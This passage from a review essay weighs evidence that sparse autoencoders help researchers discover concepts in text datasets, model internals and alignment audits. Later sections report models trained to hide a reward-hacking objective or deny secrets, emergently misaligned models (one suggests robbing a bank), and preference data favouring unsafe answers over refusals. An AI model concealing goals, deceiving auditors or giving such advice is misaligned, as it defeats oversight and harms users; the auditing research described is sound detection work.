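The losses at detection and steering therefore cannot show that SAEs are good at discovery. At most, they show which tasks SAEs should not be used for. But Peng and colleagues also point out that in the hypothesis-generation study, the SAE produced more useful hypotheses than topic models and direct prompting did. They argue that keywords and topic models are too crude to capture everything in a text, whereas SAEs turn rich but unreadable activations into precise concepts. This is an argument for an absolute advantage. Beattie and colleagues' results support such an advantage over older methods, but the evidence for one over newer agents is mixed.

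Peng and colleagues also accept that better techniques could make SAEs more competitive at acting on known concepts. They explain why SAEs currently do worse with reasons that have little to do with discovery. For example, they say prompting steers well because developers train language models to follow instructions. They count transcoders as a type of SAE and expect the best design to change. Their claim is therefore about a family of methods as it stands now, which makes it more plausible but harder to refute with a bad result from any one SAE.

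### Known concepts without the right data

Marks's main hope for interpretability is that people can use it to oversee a model's reasoning when no data isolates the problem. This differs from both detecting a known concept with good labels and discovering an unknown one.

Marks (2025), in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, argues that developers can use ordinary machine learning to train the behaviour they want if they can collect the right inputs and judge the outputs: "If you can behaviorally observe the problem, you can fix the problem." Interpretability is unlikely to do better in those cases, so Marks recommends problems where developers can't do one of these two things. For example, a model that writes code might cheat on its tests so subtly that reviewers can't tell which examples contain cheating, even though they know what cheating is.

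The experiment with professions and gender was a simple case of this. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the labels did not distinguish profession from gender. On balanced data, the classifier got the profession right only 62% of the time. Marks and others looked at the 67 latents with the most influence on the classifier and judged that 55 were related to gender. Switching off those 55 raised the accuracy to 89%, and then retraining the classifier raised it to 93%, as high as the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data.

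Gender and profession are familiar concepts, and the researchers knew which one they wanted. The SAE was useful for *acting* on a known concept, which Peng and colleagues advised against in their paper's original title. Its usefulness depended on whether labelled data could separate the concept from others, not on whether anyone had already thought of the concept.

The approach still depends on people being able to tell latents apart. Marks expected it to fail completely at distinguishing a classifier that relies on what is true from one that relies on what smart people believe. Latents for these two concepts would be active on the same texts wherever those people are right, and their labels might be identical.

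Marks guesses that finding unanticipated problems accounts for 35% of the value of interpretability. If that is roughly right, even a perfect method for discovering unknowns would provide only about a third of what people want from interpretability.

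## What have they found in collections of text?

Many discoveries that SAE defenders cite are about data. A researcher has thousands of headlines or speeches, wants to know what sets some of them apart, and uses an SAE to list candidate concepts. Peng and colleagues' argument should be strongest here, because people can check a concept by reading the texts.

### From texts to hypotheses

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, introduced a method called HypotheSAEs. It starts with texts that each have an outcome, such as whether people clicked on a headline, and ends with short descriptions that may predict the outcome. It has five steps:

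1. An embedding model turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers. This embedding takes the place of an activation, but there is only one for the whole text.
2. The researchers train a TopK SAE on the embeddings, without using the outcomes.
3. A regression predicts the outcome from the latents, with an L1 penalty on its coefficients. The researchers adjust the penalty until only 20 latents have coefficients above or below zero.
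4. GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate a chosen latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly, then describes the difference. It does this three times, and the researchers keep the description that best matches the latent on 200 texts.
5. GPT-4o-mini marks which held-out texts fit each description, and a second regression tests whether these marks predict the outcome.

The last step doesn't use the SAE, so a description has to predict the outcome without the latent that suggested it.

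Movva and colleagues also proved a limit on how much predictive power a description can lose. Let Z be 1 when the latent is active and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the outcome, scaled from 0 to 1. The latent's separation score is the difference in average outcome between the two cases:

S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|

Let Ẑ be 1 when a text fits the description. Then

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − m) / q

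Here m measures how well the description matches the latent. It is the smaller of the share of latent-activating texts that fit the description and the share of description-fitting texts that activate the latent. The number q is the smaller of the share of texts that do not activate the latent and the share that do not fit the description.

Suppose a latent is active on 10% of headlines and its description fits 10% of headlines. The average outcome is 0.60 when the latent is active and 0.45 when it is not, a separation of 0.15. If m is 0.95, the description can lose at most 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06, of that separation, so it must still separate the headlines by at least 0.09. If m is 0.84, the possible loss is 0.18, which is more than the whole separation, so the description might predict nothing. The average F1 between descriptions and latents was 0.84 on the real datasets, so the theorem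 shows why good descriptions matter, but they still have to be tested on held-out texts.

The choice of label for a latent made a large difference. For one latent on restaurant reviews, the label "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" predicted the star rating, but a vaguer label about the restaurant responding to a complaint did not.

### Tasks with known answers

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic, a topic model, groups similar embeddings into clusters, which a language model then names. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and uses a language model to describe the network's units. HypoGeniC prompts a language model to propose hypotheses from some examples and their outcomes, then revises the hypotheses when they fail.

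The first tests had known answers. The researchers took about 12,000 Wikipedia articles that editors had sorted into narrow categories and marked all articles in the five largest categories as positive. Each method had to produce five descriptions from the articles and these marks, without seeing the categories.

HypotheSAEs recovered two categories exactly, Atlantic hurricanes and episodes of *The Simpsons*. Its other three descriptions were too broad or too narrow. For example, it described roads in the northeastern United States as New York State highways. Its descriptions matched the true categories with an average F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.48 for BERTopic and 0.15 for each of the other two methods.

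The advantage over BERTopic was smaller on bills from the US Congress, at 0.67 to 0.65. A language model judge also rated BERTopic's descriptions as closer in meaning to the bills' real subjects. Clustering is therefore a strong alternative when the hidden concepts are topics, which topic models are built to find.

### Headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches

The researchers then used each method to generate 20 hypotheses on each of three real datasets. The first contained pairs of headlines from the website Upworthy, where the task was to predict which got more clicks. The second contained restaurant reviews with star ratings, and the third contained speeches from the 2005–07 US Congress, labelled by party. A hypothesis counted as significant only if it still predicted the outcome on held-out texts when the regression included the method's other 19, so near-duplicate hypotheses added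 little to a method's count.

| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total out of 60 | Cost for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes on the speeches, compared with about 10 hours for HypoGeniC and 15 for NLParam. Those two methods run a language model on every training text for every hypothesis, while an SAE computes all its latents at once.

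Headlines got more clicks when they mentioned surprise, embarrassing situations or photographs. They got fewer when they included a question for the reader or described something good for a community. Upworthy had shown each reader one of the headlines at random, so the headlines themselves caused the difference in clicks. But a headline that mentions surprise usually differs in other ways too from the one it was tested against, so the data don't show that the surprise was responsible.

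Methods that don't use an SAE also made some of these findings. NLParam and HypoGeniC both found that questions reduce clicks, and NLParam also found the effect of surprise. To test whether the rest were new, Movva and colleagues compared them with five hypotheses from an earlier study that used a language model on the same headlines. The earlier hypotheses predicted the better headline with an AUROC of 0.59. Adding the 15 new ones raised this to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant.

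For the speeches, they compared HypotheSAEs with a classic list of 300 phrases that mark a speaker as a Republican or a Democrat. Of the 100 hypotheses they generated, 33 were significant, and 28 of those still helped after the regression accounted for the phrases. The AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.74. The hypotheses were also easier to interpret. For example, the list included "oil companies" as a Democratic phrase, while HypotheSAEs produced "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices".

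A hypothesis counts as "new" here if it adds something to one earlier list. Few political scientists would be surprised that Democrats criticised tax breaks for the wealthy and the handling of the Iraq war, or that Republicans talked more about illegal immigration.

One of the strongest signs of a Republican speech was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", a procedural request in the Senate. Republicans controlled Congress at the time, and the majority largely manages the Senate's business, so the phrase may reflect who was in power more than what Republicans believe. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs so that researchers can control for other factors when they select latents. This could remove the influence of a speech's subject or chamber, but it could not separate being a Republican from being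 in the majority, because the two always went together in this Congress. Researchers would need speeches from a Congress with a Democratic majority to do that.

### How much of the gain came from the SAE?

HypotheSAEs differs from its competitors in several ways, so its lead could come from better labelling or selection. Movva and colleagues checked this by replacing only the SAE. They tried three simpler substitutes: the raw numbers in the embeddings, the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and the units of a small neural network trained to predict the outcome.

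With the best of these replacements, the procedure produced 30 significant hypotheses, which was still enough to beat the three published competitors. With the SAE, it produced 45. The SAE's latents were also easier to describe. Their descriptions had an average F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the best replacement, whose descriptions tended to be generic.

This is some of the best evidence that SAEs help with discovery, because the comparison changes only one part of the method. Three researchers also rated the significant hypotheses for headlines and speeches. By majority vote, they found 23 of the 30 from HypotheSAEs both helpful and clear, compared with 7 from BERTopic, the next-best method.

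The comparison with language models is less conclusive. The researchers allowed the competing methods up to 50 times as much time and money as HypotheSAEs. But HypoGeniC proposed hypotheses with GPT-4o-mini, while HypotheSAEs wrote its descriptions with the stronger GPT-4o. On the speeches, NLParam and HypoGeniC also learned from only 20,000 texts, compared with 114,000 for HypotheSAEs, because using all 114,000 would have cost too much. On the headlines, though, all the methods had the full training set, and HypotheSAEs had its largest lead there.

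The SAE also lost information about the headlines. Predictions from all its latents had an AUROC 0.08 lower than predictions from the original embeddings, and larger SAEs did not help. Some of the information that predicts clicks was therefore missing from the latents before anyone chose or labelled them. On the speeches, there was no such loss, and the main limit was keeping only 20 latents.

Social scientists have begun to adapt the approach. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines SAE concepts with statistical tests designed for many hypotheses.

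### Comparing datasets and models

HypotheSAEs needs an outcome to predict, but *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs to explore texts without one. Its authors included Smith and Nanda, who had helped to make SAE research a lower priority at Google DeepMind.

The researchers ran each text through Llama-3.3-70B and recorded the highest activation of each of the roughly 65,000 latents in an SAE made by Goodfire. Llama only reads the texts, so they can come from any source, including other models. To compare two datasets, the researchers counted the texts in each that activated a given latent and looked for the largest differences. A language model then wrote new labels for the top 200 latents and summarised them as at most ten hypotheses.

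Jiang and colleagues compared this with a method that used only a language model, which read pairs of answers to the same prompt, listed their differences, and then summarised or clustered the lists. A language model judge checked the hypotheses from both methods by marking every answer that fitted them.

Grok-4, for example, cleared up ambiguities in the user's question 20 percentage points more often than the other models. On average, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences between datasets than those from the method based only on a language model, and that method cost two to eight times as much. The judge also confirmed more of the SAE's hypotheses when the researchers compared one model with many others, though the two methods did about equally well in simpler comparisons, such as a model before and after finetuning. The SAE tended to find specific habits, such as asking clarifying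 questions, while the language model described broader qualities, such as flawed reasoning.

SAEs had a clearer advantage at finding unexpected combinations. The researchers hid ten texts with odd pairings, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They recovered the hidden pairings by looking for pairs of latents that often occurred together but had unrelated labels. A language model that read all the texts found the pairings only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

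The same method found an odd correlation in the training data for Tulu 3, an open language model. Latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with latents for hope in the answers, because many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu had learned to use the phrase, mostly for problems with several parts and a named character, including some programming problems. Meta's chat version of the same base model never used it.

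This discovery passed an independent test on the model, and the language model baseline had missed it. But Tulu's developers already knew the phrase, because they had put it in the instructions for generating the data. Counting the most common sentences in the answers might also have found it. Unlike such a count, the SAE linked the phrase to particular kinds of prompt, which made it possible to predict when the model would say it.

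Jiang and colleagues also used SAEs for a known-concept task, finding texts with a property that the user describes. SAEs matched or beat ordinary embedding search on most of their datasets. When the researchers searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text *about* loops, while the SAE returned one that repeated itself. This success does not fit the rule that SAEs are only good for unknown concepts. The user had a description but no labelled examples to train a probe on.

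A related method, BehaviorBox, by Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), looks for specific kinds of text on which one language model does better than another.

### What people reward in chatbots

Developers often train chatbots on human preferences. People choose the better of two answers to a prompt, and the chatbot learns to write answers like the ones they chose. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to find out which qualities people favored in seven public datasets of such choices.

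The researchers subtracted the embedding of one answer from that of the other and trained an SAE on the differences. It needed only 32 latents, with about four active for each pair. A latent could be positive or negative, depending on which answer had more of the property it represented. GPT-5 described the latents, and the researchers dropped any latent whose description did not match its activity on new pairs. They then estimated how much each property changed an answer's chance of winning, controlling for length.

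The most important discovery was that on LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. This was the largest effect in the dataset. Users often preferred an answer with unsafe content to one that correctly refused.

To test whether this mattered, the researchers trained a reward model, which learns to predict people's choices, on the LMArena data. On a safety test where random guessing would score 25%, the model scored 8.9%. They then reversed the choices in the 1,000 pairs where the latent was strongest and trained the model again. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests.

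Researchers had already seen that training on LMArena data made models less safe, so the SAE explained a known problem and showed which examples to fix. Inverse Constitutional AI prompts a language model to propose principles behind people's choices, but its top ten principles did not include the preference for unsafe answers. Movva and colleagues note that another method, which prompts language models and clusters their answers, also found that many LMArena choices conflict with safety.

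The researchers also compared the top ten preferences from their method and from Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets. Of the 50 preferences from each method, 43 of the SAE's were significant, compared with 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's. When they put both lists in one regression, 34 and 21 remained significant, so each method had found preferences that the other missed. On one dataset, about safety, Inverse Constitutional AI did better, by 8 to 4.

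Replacing the SAE with simpler parts made the results worse again. On average, 19.6 of the SAE's 32 latents had descriptions that passed the check, compared with 12.7 for single numbers from the embeddings and 4.9 for the directions of greatest variation.

Some true findings were easy to misread. In one dataset, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Most of the people who made the choices were politically in the centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism was an unlikely explanation. When the researchers read the examples, they saw that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. A model trained on these choices could still learn to avoid the subject even when it is relevant.

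The SAE's list was also incomplete. Averaged over the datasets, its latents predicted people's choices with an AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a finetuned reward model. The gap was widest on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, where the SAE scored 0.587 and the reward model 0.789. Some of the missing information may be about whether an answer suits its prompt, which the SAE could not detect because its input came only from the answers.

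### Flaws that simpler methods also found

SAEs have also exposed mistakes in datasets that researchers use to train probes. In these cases, simpler methods usually did as well.

For example, Smith and colleagues used a latent for question marks to discover that only their harmless prompts included questions. This was useful and easy to confirm by looking at the prompts, but counting how often each token appears in the harmful and harmless prompts would have revealed the same flaw.

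Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of human and AI writing. One of the latents that best separated the two groups responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, which might not distinguish human from AI writing in other datasets.

An ordinary linear probe can expose this kind of flaw too. A researcher can use the probe to score every token in a large collection of ordinary text, then read the passages with the highest scores. If a probe meant to detect AI writing responds most strongly to full stops, it has probably learned punctuation. People interpret latents the same way, but this method needs no SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues used it with an ordinary probe and reached similar conclusions about the data.

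Their other example was CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not. A latent for ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels, and many of the labels looked wrong. The researchers asked several language models to judge the sentences, and a majority vote suggested that about 25% of the labels were mistaken. On the sentences with suspect labels, the single latent matched the vote more often than the baseline probe did. A likely reason is that a probe with thousands of weights can learn the mistakes in its training labels, while a probe on one latent has too few weights to learn many of them.

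The 25% is only an estimate, because the labels come from linguistics publications, and linguists may reject sentences that a language model classifies as normal. Once researchers suspect a dataset, they can run the vote without an SAE. The latent gave them a reason to suspect this one, but a routine check of the labels would have done the same.

SAEs probably had less of an advantage in these cases because each dataset had one obvious flaw. A probe combines everything it has learned into one direction, so the texts it scores highest will show a dominant cue such as punctuation but may not reveal weaker ones. In the headlines, no single concept predicted clicks well (AUROCs were between 0.51 and 0.58), so a method that could separate many weak influences was more useful.

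### Competition from newer language models

In 2025, Movva, Peng and colleagues argued that prompting a language model was a poor way to generate hypotheses because the model could read only a few examples at a time and was not good enough at reasoning about them. Both problems have become smaller since then. The baselines for HypotheSAEs used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and Jiang and colleagues mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025, for theirs. Today's models might do considerably better with the same instructions.

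In one 2026 comparison, a language model agent built by Balasubramanian and Feizi described the content of passages better than a general-purpose SAE did. The task was to name the main concepts in single passages, not to find what predicts an outcome across thousands of them. For the second task, SAEs still have the advantage of requiring fewer language model judgements. Checking 20 hypotheses against 200,000 reviews takes four million judgements if a language model makes each one separately, but an SAE can narrow down the list before a language model reads anything.

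## What have they revealed about how models work?

Peng and colleagues' other main example of discovery concerns language models themselves. Researchers want to know what a model computes between reading a prompt and answering it, and they usually can't list the possible steps in advance. Four questions help to judge each finding. Did anyone specify the variable beforehand? Did an intervention or experiment confirm it? Did researchers try a simpler method? Could a probe have found the variable once somebody thought to look for it?

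### A rhyme chosen in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They replaced the model's MLPs with a 30-million-latent cross-layer transcoder, a close relative of the SAE. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the active latents affect one another and the model's answer.

The graph describes an imperfect imitation of the model, so the researchers tested it by changing latents in the model itself. They got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among the successes.

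Researchers prompted the model to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token after the first line, before the model had written any of the second. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line.

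The researchers then turned these latents down and turned up a latent for "green", trying one token of the prompt at a time. Only the change at the newline affected the last word. Turning down the "rabbit" latents also changed the middle of the line, so that the whole line could become "His hunger was a powerful habit". The model had been using "rabbit" to choose the words that led up to it, such as "like".

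In 25 other poems, the researchers added latents for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. A poem about moonlight, for example, continued with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This shows that the model can write towards an inserted word, but not how often it plans on its own. The researchers found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have missed the plan, or the model may not have had one.

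### Looking for plans in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is proprietary, so researchers outside Anthropic have looked for planning in models they can download. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) did this without a transcoder. The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from one rhyme to another, using 85 lines for each, and added 1.5 times that direction to the activations at a single token of a new poem.

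Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme of the second line in all 23 models tested. A model could show this effect without planning, by attending to that word when generating the rhyme. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. When the researchers steered Gemma-2-9B towards rhymes with "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing". To measure this effect, they deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. All the models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words had already made that rhyme more likely.

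Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used transcoders on five Qwen3 models and found less preparation, though they did find planning over one or two words. In the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters, latents for "accountant" were active before the model wrote "an" in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". Setting such latents to zero made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely when the models would otherwise have written "a".

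In couplets, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the latents for one rhyme's sounds with those for another at the end of the first line. The larger models then used the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words they rewrote in the middle of the second line did not suit the new rhyme any better than the original words did. The steered models were about equally likely to reach the new rhyme from either version. So these models often identify a rhyme early, but there is little evidence that they compose the whole line around it. Maar and colleagues found more evidence of preparation, possibly because they tested for it differently.

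In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether a probe could have found the plan. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the second line's rhyming word from the activation at the newline. In the largest models of the three families they tested, these probes clearly outperformed probes on the first word of the second line. In Gemma 3, the advantage in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest.

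They then replaced the newline's activation with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the second line to the other poem's rhyme up to 63% of the time, though they used only five pairs of prompts and the results varied a lot between them. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, even though probes could predict the rhyme from the newline's activation. These two models relied on the last word of the first line throughout. A researcher using only a probe would have concluded that they also store a plan at the newline.

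*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) came closest to repeating Anthropic's experiment, using public transcoders for four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-2B, strengthening the latent for a word at the newline made that word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 cases, rather than changing the line's rhyme as intended. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "around" was the added word and "out" kept the original rhyme.

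The public transcoders might have lacked the right latents, so Jacopin also tried a method that doesn't use latents. He copied the newline's entire activation, at every layer, from a poem that was identical except for the last word of the line before. The rhyme changed to the other poem's in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference small enough to be chance.

Jacopin doesn't regard this as a refutation, because the models were far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. He also chose latents by the words they promote, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced theirs back from a finished poem. But size can't fully explain where a plan is stored, since Gemma-2-9B stores it at the newline and the larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. The discovery in Claude seems real, but it doesn't hold for language models in general.

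### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They plotted when each latent was active on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found two paths that work at the same time:

- The rough path estimates the size of the answer. Latents for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a latent for sums near 92.
- The precise path works out the last digit. A latent for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a latent for sums ending in 5.

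Only one number close to 92 ends in 5, so the two paths together give 95. The researchers also tried the simplest method, which is to ask the model how it got the answer. Claude gave the wrong explanation, describing the method taught in schools of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

The latent for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in texts that weren't arithmetic exercises. One was a list of academic references in which the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the latent with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model was using the latent to add.

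Finding addition in a bibliography was surprising, since few people would look for it there. A probe trained on sums of numbers ending in 6 and 9 could also have found it, but only after someone had thought to look for that variable.

About a month earlier, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had explained addition in three open models without using an SAE. They recorded GPT-J's activations for the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which finds repeating patterns. The activations repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They also changed steadily as the numbers grew, at least up to 99. The researchers combined these patterns, and one that repeats every 100 numbers, in a formula for the activation of a number a:

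h(a) ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

Each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 has one cosine and one sine, and C is a table of weights fitted to the activations. Each pair works like a dial. On the dial for T = 10, 36 points to 6 and 59 points to 9. Adding the two angles gives 15 steps, which is one full turn plus 5, so the dial points to 5, the last digit of 36 + 59 = 95.

To test whether the model uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum and inserted the formula's version of the activation for a number from another sum. This was about 86% as effective at producing the other sum's answer as inserting the real activation. Using the same number of directions from principal component analysis was 74% as effective.

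The two accounts are compatible. The dial for T = 10 does the same job as Claude's latents for last digits, and the steady change could supply the rough size. But they come from different models, so neither directly confirms the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark also had reason to look for a dial, because earlier researchers had found a similar one in small networks trained on arithmetic. A Fourier transform suits numbers but would help little with a poem, whereas Lindsey and colleagues used the same transcoder for both.

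### A toxic persona

A model finetuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can become malicious in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied its causes in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found that GPT-4o also became malicious after finetuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank.

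The researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the activations of GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after finetuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

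The most powerful of these latents ranked only tenth by activation, so the comparison alone would not have singled it out. It activated on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down in the finetuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine latents were related to sarcasm.

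The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. These characters are likely to give bad advice, so finetuning on bad advice strengthens the imitation, and the model also adopts the rest of their behaviour.

The latent also gave an earlier warning than the misalignment test. Its activation rose clearly when only 5% of the finetuning examples were bad, whereas the test detected no misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

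But Wang and colleagues already knew about the misbehaviour and used a test for it to select the latents. When they repeated the ranking using only the finetuning data, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. Somebody would still have had to read the list and recognise which latents mattered, which is harder without knowing what has gone wrong. Audits in which the misbehaviour is unknown test this better.

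When the researchers rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers, it also sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. Anyone who read that could have guessed, without an SAE, that personas were involved, then collected examples and trained a probe. But Wang and colleagues say they progressed faster with the SAE than with simpler ways of finding directions in activation space. Difference-in-means could compare the model before and after finetuning, but someone would still have to explain the resulting direction. The SAE produced several candidates that people could interpret separately.

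*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) builds on this method, using a comparison designed to cancel out changes that come only from the subject of the finetuning data. The paper then selects latents by hand, giving priority to those with labels about jailbreaks, toxic content, mockery or refusals. By then, researchers knew roughly what they were looking for, so the procedure is partly a search for a known concept.

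### Proteins and genomes

Peng and colleagues also cite SAE research on models of proteins and genomes. Adams and others trained SAEs on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They found latents that predict properties such as thermostability, or how well a protein withstands heat. Researchers already knew about this property, but not which patterns of amino acids predict it.

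Peng and colleagues describe such latents as a source of hypotheses about how a protein's structure determines its function. Steering the model could show that it uses a pattern, but not that the pattern makes real proteins stable. To test that, biologists would have to change the amino acids in a real protein and heat it. A latent that only matches something biologists have already recorded in a database shows that the SAE works but adds nothing to biology.

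### Comparing the cases

The table applies the four questions to the three findings about language models.

| Finding | Specified beforehand? | Confirmed by intervention? | Simpler method tried? | Could a probe have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme planned at the newline | No | Yes in Claude 3.5 Haiku and a few Gemma models, no in most others | Yes, and it worked where the plan existed | Yes, but probes also read the rhyme in models that don't use it there |
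| Two paths for addition | No | Yes, by swapping latents | Yes, Fourier analysis worked on other models | Probably, with sums labelled by their digits |
| Toxic persona | The misbehaviour was known, the persona was not | Yes, by steering in both directions | Yes, but Wang and colleagues found it slower | Probably, with text by toxic characters |

The rhyming example is the best evidence that latents can lead researchers to something new. Lindsey and colleagues first guessed that the model improvised its rhymes, and they gave up that guess because of the latents they saw at the newline. Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui later studied rhyming with simple methods, but they took the idea from Lindsey and colleagues and already knew that the newline might matter. The addition and persona findings are weaker evidence, because a simpler method came first for addition and o3-mini's reasoning pointed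 to personas without an SAE.

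## Do they help auditors find hidden behaviour?

When OpenAI's researchers found the toxic persona latent, they already knew how their models misbehaved. An auditor checking a new model usually doesn't know what, if anything, is wrong with it. To test whether SAEs help in that situation, researchers train a model to have a secret, then ask people or AI agents who don't know the secret to find it. Because the researchers know the secret, they can count how often auditors find it with each tool. These experiments are the closest thing so far to a direct test of the discovery claim.

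### Anthropic's auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and others at Anthropic ran a test of this kind, which they called an auditing game. They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training in ways the developers did not intend, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

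SAEs at first seemed the best tool for finding hidden behaviour, but Marks later wrote that semantic search had proved a good baseline. Semantic search finds texts close in meaning to a query, even if they share no words with it. An investigator can search the model's training data for a behaviour they suspect and read the most similar documents, without looking at the model's activations.

Marks counted this result almost entirely against interpretability as a whole, because understanding training data without interpretability had turned out to be easier than expected.

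The discovery claim also loses support, because the game no longer shows that auditors need an SAE to find the secret. But semantic search requires the training data, and it works only if that data contains readable traces of the secret. If a developer releases a model's weights but not its training data, outside auditors can use an SAE but not semantic search.

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore gave the same game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. It tended to get stuck on its first ideas, but running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

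Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning the game. In one example, the agent used interpretability to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. The success rates may be too high, because the researchers had also used this game while developing the agent.

### Secrets that a model denies

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared SAEs with simpler tools on three kinds of secret:

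- a word, such as "gold", which the model gives hints about but never says
- an instruction written in base64, which the model follows but won't reveal
- the user's gender, which affects the model's answers although it denies knowing it

A small language model acted as the auditor. It saw one exchange with the secretive model, together with the output of one tool, and had to guess the secret. It got one guess for the word or the gender and five for the instruction.

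An SAE activates many latents that have nothing to do with the secret, so the researchers ranked them by this score:

score = (average strength on the chosen tokens) × log(1/d)

Here d is the share of ordinary tokens on which the latent is active. A latent active on one token in a thousand gets about ten times the weight of one active on half of all tokens. The auditor then saw either the automatic labels of the top latents or the vocabulary tokens closest to their directions.

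The table shows the results when the researchers asked for the secret directly. The figures for the word and the gender are the percentage of correct guesses. The figures for the instruction are a language model's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how close the best guess came.

| What the auditor saw besides the exchange | Word | Instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Labels of SAE latents | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
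| Tokens closest to SAE latents | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Tokens closest to the activation itself | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Prefilled answer | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| User's next message, written by the model | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

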